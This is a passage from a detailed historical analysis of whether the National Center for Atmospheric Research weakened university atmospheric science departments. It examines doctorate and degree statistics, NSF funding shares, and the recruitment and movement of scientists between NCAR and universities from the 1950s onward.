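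Harm could have come sooner, because when a professor leaves for Boulder, his students need a new supervisor immediately, and some may take longer to finish or give up. If this had happened on a large scale, doctorates would have dipped between about 1962 and 1965 and then recovered. The combined earth science figure was flat from 1960 to 1962, at about 250 a year, and then rose to 322 in 1963. Atmospheric science was too small a part of that figure for the flat years to mean much, and NCAR had hired few people by then. A dip of five or six atmospheric doctorates a year would not show up in these figures. Any such dip was over by 1966, when output was more than three times the planners' figure.

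NCAR could also have had an early effect by giving already enrolled students data, aircraft or a computer for their theses. That would have raised completion rates without attracting new students, and counts of degrees cannot distinguish higher completion from higher enrollment.

### Undergraduates

Bachelor's degrees rose along with doctorates, but not by much compared with the neighboring sciences. The comparison uses the National Science Foundation's *Earth, atmospheric, and ocean sciences degrees awarded, by degree level*. If the public had simply become more interested in weather, one would expect a rise in bachelor's degrees as well as doctorates.

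| Change | Atmospheric: 1966 to 1970 | Whole earth science group: 1966 to 1970 | Atmospheric: 1969–71 to 1979–81 | Whole earth science group: 1969–71 to 1979–81 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's | +26% | +96% | +48% | +92% |
| Master's | +38% | +48% | +23% | +57% |
| Doctorates | +62% | +23% | +54% | +12% |

In both periods, atmospheric science grew more slowly than neighboring fields in bachelor's and master's degrees but faster in doctorates. This pattern is consistent with research jobs and money attracting graduate students, some of whom had first degrees in physics or mathematics, as the planners had hoped. If so, NCAR was part of the attraction, but so were NSF's research grants, which often pay graduate students.

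The whole group is not an ideal comparison for undergraduates because geology dominates it. *Recent and Future Trends in U.S. Undergraduate Meteorology Enrollments* (Knox 2008) describes rapid gains in the geosciences until the mid-1980s, then a steep decline in geology. Bachelor's degrees in the group fell from 7,925 in 1984 to 2,728 in 1991. Those in atmospheric science fell much less over the same years, from 478 to 360.

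Knox found that bachelor's degrees in meteorology rose by 161 percent between 1968 and 2004, while bachelor's degrees in all subjects rose by 122 percent and those in the physical sciences fell by 7 percent. Roman Czujko of AIP told Knox that he had only moderate confidence in the number for any one year, because of problems in classifying such a small field, but high confidence in the rate of change.

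Good enrollment figures are scarcer than degree figures. In a directory kept by the American Meteorological Society and UCAR, 36 institutions reported 2,091 undergraduate majors in fall 1999, an average of 58. In fall 2005, 22 institutions reported 2,154, an average of 98. Knox thought this 69 percent rise in the average was probably a bit too high, because fewer small programs had reported for 2005.

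Research seems to have had little to do with this later boom. Knox mentions the 1996 film *Twister*, the Weather Channel, the web, Hurricane Katrina and the growing prominence of climate change. He estimated that there were about 285 entry-level jobs a year for 567 new graduates. NCAR employs research scientists, so it probably contributed little to this surplus of graduates, and the bachelor's series after about 1995 is therefore weak evidence about its effect either way.

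Vali, Anthes and colleagues, however, surveyed UCAR's universities in *Wanted* and found that applications to doctoral programs had dropped significantly between 1995–96 and 1999–2000. They urged the field to look for more qualified applicants whatever the reason for the drop. Doctorates fell to 116 in 2001 and 117 in 2002, then recovered. Department heads had made a similar complaint in 1958, when they had assistantships they could not fill. After four decades with a national center, universities were still short of good candidates, though they were now looking for far more of them.

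### Other explanations

Several things besides NCAR could have raised the number of doctorates, and comparison with other fields removes some of them better than others.

After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, Congress passed the National Defense Education Act of 1958, which paid for graduate fellowships. The National Academies' study calls the 1960s the period of highest sustained growth in PhD output since graduate education began. Meteorology students benefited like everyone else, and this general expansion of graduate schools is probably enough to explain most of the rise between 1966 and 1970. It cannot explain why atmospheric science kept growing in the 1970s, when doctorates in the physical sciences and engineering were falling.

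Weather satellites and computer forecasting are a more serious problem. They gave meteorologists new data and methods but mattered far less to chemists or engineers, and the first weather satellite flew the year NCAR opened. National totals can't distinguish a student who chose meteorology in 1965 because of satellite pictures from one who chose it because of NCAR, and some students may have had both reasons.

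Interest in climate change may well have contributed to the jump in the 1990s, when average output rose by half, but it is a less likely cause of the growth around 1976. Most students who finished then had entered graduate school around 1970, when few people outside the field worried about the climate.

Women account for about two-thirds of the growth in atmospheric doctorates between 1980 and 2006. They earned 8 of the 90 doctorates in 1980 and 46 of the 147 in 2006, while men's doctorates rose only from 82 to 99. Women entered every field of science in greater numbers, so the National Center for Atmospheric Research is unlikely to explain their increase in this one. Women account for little of the growth in the 1970s, since men earned about 25 of the 29 additional doctorates a year between 1969–71 and 1979–81.

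SERC's *Geoscience Workforce Trends*, from a science education center at Carleton College, attributes the average growth in geoscience doctorates over three decades directly to international students. If atmospheric science followed the same pattern, American departments were growing by recruiting from a much larger pool than the one the planners had worried about. A strong national center may have helped attract these students, but American universities in general also attracted them.

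Women and foreign students together could account for most of the growth in doctorates after 1980. The 1970s are the only period when atmospheric science clearly differed from other sciences in a way that demographic change does not readily explain.

### How many departments there are

UCAR's growth is an imperfect measure of the growth of university departments. A conference abstract by Sehtna (2010), *UCAR and NCAR at 100*, gives the usual figures of 14 member universities in 1960 and 75 in 2010. The abstract is a joke, written as if in 2060, and its author's name is Richard Anthes spelled backward, but the figures for 1960 and 2010 seem to be meant seriously. UCAR now has 129 members, about nine times as many as in 1960.

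UCAR membership counts the universities that have joined the corporation, though, and the qualifications for joining have changed. The original members had doctoral programs in atmospheric science. By 2010, according to the same abstract, membership had broadened well beyond that field into neighboring disciplines. A university can join decades after it founds its department, or without having one. AIP found more than 50 UCAR members that had reported no degrees in atmospheric science and meteorology between 2019 and 2023. The University of Nevada at Reno, Ohio State and Utah State awarded doctorates in the field in those years but were not members.

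AIP's roster, which allows a better count, lists 92 American institutions that awarded at least one degree in the field in those five years. Of these, 42 awarded doctorates, and another six awarded master's degrees but no doctorates. The University Committee included thirteen doctoral departments in 1958, so by this measure the number of doctoral programs roughly tripled.

Forty-two is a minimum. Besides Chicago, the universities that reported nothing under the code include Harvard, Columbia, Caltech and Georgia Tech, and at least some of them probably train atmospheric scientists under another label. A *Survey of Graduate Degree Procedures in Atmospheric Sciences* from the 1990s covered 67 universities with graduate degrees. That total includes Canadian universities, related fields and programs that stopped at the master's, so it is not evidence that the number of departments has fallen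 since.

The average department awarded 0.8 doctorates a year in 1958. The later figures, 154 doctorates from 42 programs, average 3.7 a year per program. The fifteenfold increase in doctorates combines a 3.2-fold increase in the number of programs with a 4.8-fold increase in the average program's output. If Chicago and the others were in the count, the increase in programs would be larger, but the typical department has still grown a great deal.

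Anyone who worried that departments were too small to survive the loss of a professor would want to see that change. But universities vary widely around the averages. From 2019 to 2023, ten universities awarded more than half of the doctorates, while eight awarded five or fewer each over the five years. By this measure, those eight are about as small as the typical department was before NCAR.

Albany and Michigan produced the most doctorates in AIP's roster, with 53 and 52 in five years. Both universities founded their departments in 1963, when NCAR was in the middle of its first hiring. Albany admitted its first students that year, but Michigan had created a chair in meteorology in 1954 and offered graduate degrees by the late 1950s, according to the University of Michigan's *Atmospheric, Oceanic & Space Sciences*. These two cases show that a university could still build a department while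 NCAR was recruiting from the same small pool of scientists. They prove little more than that, since departments that failed to find staff in 1963 would not be on the list.

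## Research money for universities and for NCAR

Research grants pay many graduate students, so the growth in doctorates depended partly on money. In 1958 and 1959 the universities asked for their own research money to be doubled and for an institute that would cost $14–15 million a year. By the early 1970s, NSF's grants alone, adjusted for inflation, were about 50% more than the research budget the universities had requested. NCAR was still smaller than planned.

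Grants might have grown even more without NCAR, and the budgets can only partly settle whether they would have.

### NSF's total

The National Academies' *The Changing Context for Atmospheric Science*, a chapter of a 2007 review of the National Science Foundation's (NSF's) support for the field, gives NSF's spending for several years in 1996 dollars. The figure for 1966 comes from NSF. The table converts between 1996 dollars and each year's dollars using the consumer price index.

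| Year | NSF atmospheric science, $ million at the time | 1996 $ million |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 3 | 16 |
| 1959 | 10 | 54 |
| 1966 | 27 | 129 |
| 1972 | 33 | 122 |
| 1976–80 | about 50 a year | 119 |
| 1996–2000 | about 150 a year | 144 |
| 2004 | 236 | 196 |

The total more than tripled between 1958 and 1959, before NCAR existed. According to Hallgren, NSF's associate director, Paul Klopsteg, told the Academy's meteorology committee in June 1958 that NSF would substantially support basic atmospheric research in fiscal 1959 if it received good proposals. The campaign for an institute may still have encouraged NSF to spend more.

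Much of this early money probably went to people outside the main departments. In the survey by the University Committee on Atmospheric Research, the military supplied 90 percent of the federal money, so NSF can have supplied no more than about $350,000 of the seventeen universities' $3.5 million in 1958. NSF's total for atmospheric science that year was about $3 million, so it must either have supported a good deal of work elsewhere or have defined the field more broadly than the universities did.

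The growth stopped after 1966. After inflation, NSF spent about 8 percent less on the field in the late 1970s than in 1966, though the 1966 figure includes some education and institutional support that later figures may omit. Extra NSF money therefore can't explain why atmospheric doctorates outgrew those in other sciences during the 1970s. The large increases before 1966 might explain this, since doctorates take years to complete, and so might money from other agencies.

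### The first few years

The universities wanted an extra $1.5–2 million a year immediately, as a step toward doubling their research money, partly to cover inflation and the rising cost of computers and aircraft. Their estimate did not include new campus research facilities, so they were assuming that someone else would pay for the largest equipment.

NCAR's budget started far below the plan. The planned figures below add together operating and capital costs.

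| Fiscal year | Planned, $ million | Actual or expected, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 1.2 | 0.5 in NSF's budget, unspent that year |
| 1961 | 16.6 | at least 0.5, carried over from 1960 |
| 1962 | 10.8 | 1.5, planned request |
| 1963 | 14.3 | 6.5, planned request |
| 1964 | 14.1 | 9.3, committed by NSF |
| 1965 | 14.3 | – |

The expected figures through 1963 come from Hallgren's account of plans that UCAR's executive committee discussed in January 1961. The 1964 figure comes from the National Science Foundation's *Financial Report for Fiscal Year 1964*. That year, NCAR had about two-thirds of the money its planners had projected. Much of the gap in the earlier years came from construction. The planners had budgeted $12.4 million for the main building in fiscal 1961, when they expected construction to begin.

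It is harder to say when the universities' funding doubled. They had asked for an extra $3.9 million a year from all agencies together. According to Physics Today, NSF grants to universities rose by more than 150 percent between 1959 and 1963. A 150 percent increase would have supplied the full $3.9 million only if those grants were at least $2.6 million in 1959. That is possible, given NSF's total of $10 million, but it would be a big jump from $350,000 or less the year before.

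By 1966 the universities' position looks more secure. NSF spent $23.6 million on atmospheric research that year. That would have left $9.3 million for research outside NCAR if NCAR's budget had reached the full $14.3 million planned for 1965, or $14.3 million if it had stayed at its 1964 level. Inflation had raised the universities' target from $7.4 million to about $8.3 million, which NSF alone could have met by 1966 if most of the remaining money went to universities. Some of it went elsewhere, but the universities also had military money.

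In fiscal 1964 NSF gave universities $657,000 for atmospheric research facilities, one-fourteenth of what it gave NCAR. It gave universities $5 million for physics facilities and about the same for oceanographic facilities. NCAR received nearly half of the $19.3 million that NSF spent on its national research centers, which also included three observatories. NCAR's planners had intended to concentrate large equipment in one place. A department that wanted its own aircraft or radar had less chance of getting one from NSF, though it could ask to use NCAR's.

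### Grants and facilities since the 1970s

The 2007 review also shows how NSF's Division of Atmospheric Sciences, which funds both NCAR and most of the field's NSF grants, divided its budget over about thirty years. The National Academies give percentages, which the next table converts to rough amounts by applying the earlier ones to the 1972 total and the later ones to the 2004 total.

| Part of the division's budget | Share, 1970s | Share, 2004 | 1970s, 1996 $ million | 2004, 1996 $ million |
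|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core research grants | 50% | 38% | 61 | 74 |
| Science at NCAR | 23% | 18% | 28 | 35 |
| Facilities at NCAR and universities | 23% | 33% | 28 | 65 |
| Other, including NSF-wide programs | 4% | 11% | 5 | 22 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 122 | 196 |

By these estimates, grants rose by about 22 percent and science at NCAR by about 26 percent, while spending on facilities more than doubled. The National Academies describe core grants as "about constant in total dollars", so 22 percent may be too high. In either case, grants and science at NCAR both received a smaller share of the money, as more went to equipment and new NSF-wide programs. If science at NCAR had grown at the expense of grants, its share would probably have risen while theirs fell.

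NCAR also runs some of the facilities, so its total share is larger than its share for science. In the 1970s it could have received at most 46 percent of the division's budget, even if it had run every facility. By 2004 the maximum was about 37 percent, because facilities run by other organizations had received $27 million of new money since 1982. These rough estimates give little reason to think that NCAR's total share rose.

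The same figures make it possible to compare the requests of 1958 and 1959 with what each side eventually got.

| 1996 $ million a year | Requested | Early 1970s | 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| University research | 40, from all agencies | 61, NSF core grants alone | 74, NSF core grants alone |
| The institute | 77, by fiscal 1965 | 56 at most | 73 at most |

Universities receive most core grants, though some go to companies and other organizations. The table also omits NCAR's money from other agencies. Even so, universities did better relative to NCAR than originally planned. They were supposed to end up with about a third of the combined money, but by the early 1970s they had roughly half or more of what NSF's atmospheric division spent on grants and NCAR together.

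The field grew faster than this money did. In 1996 dollars, NSF's core grants fell from about $1 million for each new atmospheric doctorate in the early 1970s to a little over $500,000 by 2004. A professor in 2004 could reasonably feel short of money even though the total had risen.

Judging by its agreements with NSF, NCAR's own budget has not grown rapidly since then. An agreement with UCAR that ran from October 1987 to September 1993 was worth $428.5 million, according to Grantome, a website that republishes grant records. That is about $71 million a year, or roughly $86 million in 1996 dollars. The current five-year agreement has a ceiling of about $938 million, or roughly $97 million a year in 1996 dollars, an increase of only about 13 percent over more than thirty years. Neither figure is an exact measure of NCAR's budget, because the current ceiling includes transfers from other agencies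 and the older agreement may cover other UCAR activities.

### What the grants pay for

*Modes of Support and Key Activities*, another chapter of the National Academies' 2007 review, reports that NSF's grants in the field supported an average of 570 graduate students a year over the ten years before the review. That was over half the number of graduate students in atmospheric science departments. Some of the 570 may have been studying in chemistry, physics or engineering departments, since NSF also gives atmospheric grants to people there.

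In fiscal 2003 the division received about 800 proposals and made about 300 awards, which averaged $127,000 a year for three years. An award could cover up to two months of a professor's summer salary, students, travel, computing and university overhead. At that rate, about 900 awards would have been running at any time, supporting roughly two graduate students for every three awards.

The length of contracts also mattered. In 1958 the universities complained that military contracts often lasted a year or less, which made it hard to commit money to a student. They asked for contracts of at least three years and eventually got them from NSF, an improvement that did not depend on NCAR's existence.

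These grants were a little smaller than the NSF average of $136,000 a year and the geosciences average of $147,000. One possible reason is that many atmospheric scientists use NCAR's models, computers and instruments without paying for them from a grant. NCAR scientists also often join university projects as co-investigators while NCAR pays their salaries.

Science at NCAR received about $35 million in 2004, in 1996 dollars. If that money had gone to universities instead, it would have kept about 325 more NSF atmospheric grants of average size running, an increase of more than a third. At the usual ratio of students to grants, those grants would have supported around 200 more graduate students.

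This is a large potential loss to the departments, but only if the whole sum would have gone to grants. The estimate also leaves out facilities. NSF would have saved more by closing NCAR entirely, but it would then have had to provide aircraft and computers elsewhere or leave university scientists without them. Some of the 325 grants would have gone to former NCAR scientists who had moved their research to universities.

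### Did NCAR's money come out of grants?

The best period for checking whether NCAR took money that would have gone to grants is 1966 to 1980, when the budget of NSF's atmospheric division was flat after inflation. The division could not increase NCAR's funding in real terms without spending less on something else. Grants were a real alternative, as the National Science Board's earlier doubts about a central laboratory had shown. In their 2007 review, the National Academies similarly argue that money to buy and maintain facilities will have to come from research if the division's budget does not grow faster than inflation.

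But Congress may have been willing to pay for a national laboratory when it would not have spent the same amount on small grants. In that case, part of NCAR's budget was extra money for the field. The $250,000 that Colorado's legislature voted to buy the site in Boulder was plainly extra, since the legislature would hardly have spent it on research grants for Chicago or MIT. The institute also gave the universities something to campaign for. When Houghton testified to a congressional subcommittee in June 1959, he asked for money for both the institute and other atmospheric research.

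The episode that led to his testimony is the closest thing to a direct test from the early years. In May 1959 the House Appropriations Committee removed the institute's $500,000 line from NSF's budget. NSF had told the universities that it could give the institute more money from other parts of its budget if the line passed, but not if Congress deleted it. The Senate restored the money, and the final bill kept it.

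NSF could therefore move money toward the institute once Congress had approved it, so the two budgets were not completely separate. But the extra money would not necessarily have come from atmospheric grants, since NSF also funded biology, chemistry and other fields. If the House had won, Congress might have left the $500,000 in NSF's budget for other research, or not spent it at all.

A better test would follow NCAR's budget and university grants year by year. Years in which both rose would prove little, because Congress spent more on nearly all of science after Sputnik. The test should focus on years when NCAR's budget changed for reasons that had little to do with the universities, such as the construction of its building or the purchase of a computer. NCAR's money probably came from university grants if those grants dipped in those years and recovered afterward, and from somewhere else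 if they stayed on their usual path.

Cuts to NCAR's budget would be just as informative. If Congress reduced that budget and university grants rose by a similar amount, the two were competing for the same money. If the savings left atmospheric science altogether, professors who had hoped to gain from a smaller NCAR would not benefit. The attempt to break up NCAR in 2025–26 could have tested this if a judge had not blocked it.

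The shares from the 1970s and 2004 do not show whether grants fell and recovered in between, which might have happened several times. They do make it hard to believe the strong version of the crowding-out argument, in which NCAR steadily absorbed more of the grant budget. The success rate for grant proposals is also evidence against this version, because it stayed between roughly 40 and 50 percent, with little trend, for about two decades before the 2007 review, although scientists were submitting more proposals. The approximate figures for 2003 imply a slightly lower rate of 38 percent, compared with 28 percent for NSF as a whole.

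A more limited version of the crowding-out claim remains plausible. NCAR could have taken a large share of research money when it was founded and kept most of it, leaving university grants permanently lower than they would otherwise have been. Later budgets cannot rule this out, because grants' share could have stayed steady for decades after the initial loss.

### University centers

NSF later funded smaller research centers at universities, which are another case for studying how a center's budget can affect grants. It created its Engineering Research Centers in the 1980s and then its Science and Technology Centers. Each center runs for ten years, usually on $2–5 million a year. By 2006 Boston University, Colorado State and the University of Massachusetts at Amherst were leading such centers in atmospheric science, and Oklahoma had a large computing project. These four projects together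 received about $12 million a year.

Most of the money for centers like these came from parts of NSF outside the atmospheric division, so the universities gained research money that the division might never have received for ordinary grants. This supports the idea that a center can increase a field's total funding.

A center can bring in new money at first but compete for existing money later. Earlier centers at Oklahoma and the Scripps Institution of Oceanography lost their special funding after about ten years, and their scientists continued the work by winning money from the atmospheric division's core budget, in competition with everyone else. NSF never set an end date for NCAR, but the same could happen if a center's costs continue after the enthusiasm that created it fades.

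### Money from other agencies

NSF provides a fairly small share of federal money for atmospheric research. NASA, NOAA and the Departments of Defense and Energy also fund this research, but much of their money goes to their own laboratories or to specific missions. NSF matters more to professors because it gives most of its money to outside scientists and will fund research with no immediate use.

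In the spring of 1958, the military was the universities' main sponsor, and predictions of its future funding conflicted. Earl Droessler, then at the Defense Department, told Houghton that the military's funding of basic atmospheric research would rise by about 25 percent, but the Air Force and Navy offices that gave out much of the money thought they might have less than before. The Defense Department planned to place about half of its atmospheric research funds with universities.

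The Weather Bureau, which later became part of NOAA, also sought new money. In May 1958 its chief, Francis Reichelderfer, said that it had asked Congress for about $10 million for satellite instruments, radar, aircraft and experimental meteorology. That was almost three times what the seventeen universities received for research from all sources. The Bureau was therefore another possible competitor for new money in the field, and it asked for a large sum before NCAR did.

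Universities still received some military money for basic research after NCAR opened. In 1963, three years after NSF signed the contract for NCAR, Edward Lorenz of MIT published the paper that introduced chaos theory to meteorology. He showed that in a simple model of fluid motion, two almost identical states can soon become completely different, which limits how far ahead anyone can forecast the weather. The Air Force helped fund the work. This is only one case, but it is an important one.

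The National Academies found that NASA and the Defense Department had reduced their funding for basic atmospheric research in the five to ten years before 2007, and expected more scientists to turn to NSF as a result. That would make NSF grants harder to win even if NCAR's budget stayed the same, so a professor who lost a grant in those years might have blamed NCAR when the cause was a cut at NASA.

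## Where NCAR's scientists came from and where they went

Determining whether NCAR emptied university departments requires a list of its scientists in the 1960s, with the job each held before coming to Boulder and the next job after leaving. Hallgren's history has no such list, and a budget does not show whom a laboratory hired. The material to compile one may survive in the NCAR Archives in Boulder, in folders cataloged as *NCAR senior scientific staff, 1960s* and *Scientific personal, 1961-1963*.

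Only a few careers can be traced without it. The largest known group of early scientists came from a solar observatory, and at least one of the first recruits soon left for a university. This is some evidence against the idea that NCAR drew many scientists away from universities, but too few careers are known to rule it out.

### The first recruits

In 1959 UCAR's trustees, who represented its member universities, first tried to recruit James Van Allen, a professor at the University of Iowa, to direct the new center. He seemed interested but withdrew in November. Iowa did not belong to UCAR, so it would have lost a leading scientist to a project it had no say in. The trustees then chose Roberts, an astronomer.

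Roberts nominated Philip Thompson, an Air Force lieutenant colonel stationed in Sweden, as associate director. In the spring of 1961 he proposed six people for the scientific staff: Patrick Squires, James Lodge, Vincent Lally, Peter Meyer, Aksel Wiin-Nielsen and Andrew Skumanich. Hallgren doesn't give a previous employer for any of the six.

A much larger group arrived at the end of 1961, when UCAR merged with the High Altitude Observatory, which Roberts had directed. Its staff of 58 included about 14 scientists with doctorates. The observatory studied the Sun from a mountain station at Climax, Colorado, which Harvard had opened in 1940. The University of Colorado became the observatory's only university sponsor after Harvard withdrew in the mid-1950s.

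| Previous position | Scientists | Who they were |
|---|---|---|
| University meteorology faculty | 0 known | – |
| New doctorate | 0 known | – |
| Government or military | 1 | Thompson |
| Abroad | 0 known | – |
| Another discipline | about 14 | The observatory's scientists, presumably including Roberts |
| Unknown | 6 | The six proposed in spring 1961 |

Between zero and six of these 21 people, or 0 to 29 percent, could therefore have been meteorology professors. Excluding the observatory, the range is 0 to 86 percent, which is too wide to be very useful.

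Even the observatory's scientists may not all belong in the "another discipline" row. From 1956 to 1959 the observatory ran an institute that studied the Sun's effects on weather, so it had reason to employ meteorologists. Paul Julian, for example, had a doctorate in meteorology from Penn State and spent five years at the observatory before joining NCAR's research staff, according to Project 1947's *Appendix X*, a set of contributors' biographies. If he never held a faculty post, no department lost a professor when he joined NCAR, though a department might have wanted to hire him.

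The sample also stops before most of the hiring. At the end of 1962, NCAR's Laboratory of Atmospheric Sciences, the division that did most of its weather research, had only 40 percent of its intended staff. Hallgren names some of the people who became prominent later but does not give their earlier jobs either. They include William Kellogg, who took over the laboratory, and Akira Kasahara and Warren Washington, who began building a model of the global atmosphere in 1964.

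Still, the planners had expected 25 to 30 of the permanent scientists to come from outside meteorology, and the merger with the observatory supplied about half that number at once. This mattered for the departments because NCAR could begin research immediately, without first persuading 14 professors to move to Colorado.

### The complaint of 1961

The clearest sign that NCAR's hiring annoyed the universities is Hallgren's parenthetical remark that NCAR was still recruiting vigorously in late 1961 despite displeasure from some department heads. Her note cites only a letter from Seymour Hess of Florida State University to Thompson, dated 8 May 1961. She doesn't quote the letter or name anyone else who objected.

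Hess knew how few trained people there were, because he had led the University Committee's group on manpower in 1958 and had drawn up its request to the Sloan Foundation for fellowships. He wrote within weeks of the meetings at which Roberts proposed the first scientists. Thompson was probably already recruiting before his assignment to NCAR formally began in July. UCAR's *The Nineteen Sixties* (2010) credits Thompson with attracting many outstanding researchers to join or visit. A department head who had just lost one of them might have viewed his recruiting less favorably.

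The dispute doesn't seem to have gone very far. Florida State stayed in UCAR, and Hess joined its executive committee in 1965 and became its secretary in 1968. Hallgren wrote little about the complaint in her history, perhaps because UCAR's trustees commissioned it. But she reported other quarrels, including one in which Johns Hopkins's provost was irritated by how the trustees had run the search for a director. If several universities had formally protested about hiring, she would probably have mentioned it.

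Concern about where NCAR found its senior people came up again in March 1965, when a committee of university scientists that UCAR had set up to evaluate NCAR's research advised the center to seek scientific leaders from any available source. Hallgren takes this to mean "not just from the universities". The committee may have wanted to protect departments, or it may have thought the best candidates worked elsewhere. Either way, the advice suggests that NCAR had been looking for leaders mainly in universities.

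NCAR and new university departments both recruited scientists from the older departments. When the universities formed UCAR, its members offered nearly all the doctoral programs in atmospheric science. By October 1962 other universities had started programs, and about ten wanted to join UCAR. If each of those ten had hired three scientists, they would have taken 30, the number that planners expected NCAR to take permanently from the atmospheric sciences. Heads of the older departments had good reason to complain about losing staff in the early 1960s, but scientists who left were as likely to go to a new department as to NCAR.

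### Joint appointments and visitors

Joint appointments could soften the competition by letting a scientist work for both NCAR and a university. UCAR's trustees authorized a committee on joint appointments in April 1961, a few weeks before Hess wrote his letter. Its chairman, Morris Neiburger of UCLA, had warned in 1958 that a large institute would strip the universities of meteorologists.

His committee's report in October put few limits on NCAR. It recommended giving the director as much discretion as possible until he had enough experience to write specific rules. The main test for an appointment would be whether it advanced the atmospheric sciences as a whole, and a visitor should neither gain nor lose by the appointment. NCAR could also pay for its own staff to make short visits to universities, for example to give lectures.

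These rules protected the visiting scientist better than the department. A professor would not lose money by spending a year in Boulder, but the recommendations, as Hallgren summarizes them, did not require NCAR to consult the department head, limit how many scientists it took from one place or help pay for a substitute. Under the test of overall advancement, NCAR could even justify taking a department's best scientist if that person would accomplish more with its equipment.

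Visits to NCAR probably did departments little harm in the first few years, because most visitors stayed for the summer or less and missed hardly any teaching. Roberts reported that NCAR's first publications would come from the visitors' work with the permanent staff.

Such short visits could not have produced the staff the planners wanted, half of whom were to be visitors. The planners expected visitors to fill about 54 scientific posts at any one time by 1965. If each visitor stayed for twelve weeks, NCAR would have needed about 234 a year, in a field that had only about 300 research scientists in 1958. So the departments avoided the long absences the plan implied, but NCAR had to rely more on permanent staff, which was the greater worry for anyone concerned about draining the departments of scientists.

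In 1965 NCAR added an arrangement for sending its own scientists to universities. A scientist could become an affiliate professor for a three-year term and had to spend at least one full semester at the university. NCAR would pay half the salary for that semester and all of it for shorter visits of up to six weeks a year. Squires was the first candidate, for a post at Colorado State University. Julian later held one at the University of Chicago.

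Roberts originally suggested a semester every two years, so the final minimum of one semester every three years gave the universities somewhat less. At that rate, a department would need six affiliates to replace the teaching time of one professor who had left for Boulder. A single affiliate could still be valuable to a small department with nobody else in that specialty.

### Moving back to universities

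Wiin-Nielsen is the best-documented case of someone leaving NCAR for a university. UCAR's executive committee considered his appointment in the spring of 1961, and in 1962 he helped write a report on NCAR's computers. By the spring of 1964 he was at the University of Michigan, which had founded its department the year before. He soon represented Michigan on UCAR's council and later joined the committee that evaluated NCAR's research.

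Michigan therefore gained an established scientist within about three years of NCAR hiring him. American universities as a whole also gained if he had come to NCAR from the government or from abroad. If he had left another American department for NCAR in 1961, he had only moved from one university to another, with a stay at NCAR in between.

This is only one case, and the evaluation committee evidently thought too few people were leaving. In March 1966 it asked NCAR to develop procedures for a continuing turnover of "a substantial fraction of the research staff". The committee's members were all university scientists with an obvious interest in seeing NCAR's staff move to faculties, but they would hardly have needed to ask if most of the scientists had been leaving after three or four years.

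Postdoctoral fellows were more likely to move on, since their appointments were temporary. In 1963, NCAR began a lecture and seminar series for them that became the Advanced Study Program. According to UCAR's account of the decade, fellows came for one to two years. Roberts's staff had hoped for ten at a time, but a lack of money limited the program to three appointments in 1964. It made five for 1965–66 and reached ten for 1966–67.

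Ten fellows equaled a quarter of the number of American doctorates awarded in atmospheric science in 1967, though some fellows came from other sciences, as NCAR intended. The program keeps about ten young scientists out of faculty jobs at any time. It could more than make up for this if fellows later joined universities as better researchers, or if physicists who came to Boulder stayed in atmospheric science. Hallgren's history doesn't cover the fellows' later careers, so we can't tell from it how many became professors. A budget cut that reduced the number of fellows hurt the part of NCAR most likely to supply university departments with scientists.

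There is even less evidence about doctoral students. Before the merger, scientists from the High Altitude Observatory taught in the University of Colorado's Department of Astro-Geophysics, which began instruction in 1957. By 1960 the department had about twenty graduate students and had awarded several doctorates. Several theses used data from the observatory's 1952 eclipse expedition to Sudan. This shows that scientists in Boulder could train students, but this work began before NCAR existed and can't be credited to it.

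From 1966 NCAR ran summer courses on research aircraft and computing for graduate students, and invited students to its summer colloquia. The aircraft course lasted eight weeks. The students remained enrolled at their own universities, so their departments got some training for them at little cost. This training differed from doctoral supervision, and the two should be counted separately.

Some senior scientists came to NCAR and never returned to a university faculty. Richard Anthes left the federal hurricane laboratory for Penn State in 1971 and taught there for most of the next ten years. He moved to NCAR in 1981, became its director in 1986 and was president of UCAR from 1988 to 2012. His move to NCAR came long after the initial period in which the planners had expected any drain on university faculties.

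### What a senior loss costs

In their manpower calculation, the planners counted a new PhD as equal to the professor who left. To see how much difference this makes, suppose NCAR hires ten established professors. Their posts stay empty for a year, and then ten new PhDs fill them. At the start of the fourth year, five established scientists leave NCAR for other university posts.

Count an established scientist as 1 and a new PhD as 0.4, rising by 0.1 a year until they are equal. The weights are guesses about how much research and supervision each can do. If E is the number of established scientists who have moved from NCAR to universities, J is the number of new PhDs and w is their current weight, the effect on the universities is:

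−10 + wJ + E

The second, third and fourth columns below assume that all ten new PhDs would otherwise have gone into government forecasting, but in the fourth, nobody leaves NCAR for a university. In the last column, five scientists leave NCAR for universities, but five of the new PhDs would have become professors anyway, so only the other five are a gain.

| Year | Change in headcount | Weighted change | Weighted, nobody leaves NCAR | Weighted, half the PhDs were faculty-bound |
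|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| 2 | 0 | −6 | −6 | −8 |
| 3 | 0 | −5 | −5 | −7.5 |
| 4 | +5 | +1 | −4 | −2 |
| 5 | +5 | +2 | −3 | −1.5 |
| 6 | +5 | +3 | −2 | −1 |
| 7 | +5 | +4 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 8 | +5 | +5 | 0 | 0 |
| Total, in senior scientist-years | – | −6 | −31 | −30.5 |

The universities recover by headcount in the second year, but by the weighted measure they are worse off until the fourth year and do not make up the accumulated loss until the tenth. If nobody leaves NCAR, or if half of the new PhDs would have become professors anyway, the universities lose about 31 years of a senior scientist's work and only return to their starting level.

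Hess and the planners could therefore both have been right. A department head in 1961 faced the conditions in the table's first year, when everyone loses. The planners were thinking about later years, and their optimism depended on new people entering the field and scientists returning to universities. The 1966 complaint about turnover makes it doubtful that as many as half of NCAR's early recruits left for university faculties as quickly as in the example.

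### Chicago, New York and Florida State

If NCAR did serious damage, it should show up in particular departments. Chicago is an obvious one to check, because it was among the strongest in the 1950s and is missing from recent degree counts, though perhaps only because it uses a different label. Horace Byers, who had represented Chicago on the University Committee, left for another university, Texas A&M, which he represented in UCAR by 1967.

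Chicago had other well-known meteorologists throughout this period. Roscoe Braham had worked on the plans for the institute in 1958, and in 1967 he was still at Chicago and representing it in UCAR. George Platzman and Tetsuya Fujita also served on UCAR and NCAR committees for Chicago in the mid-1960s. In 1970 the university took part in NCAR's National Hail Research Experiment. So the department had not collapsed during NCAR's first decade, but the names of a few professors are not enough to tell whether it had shrunk.

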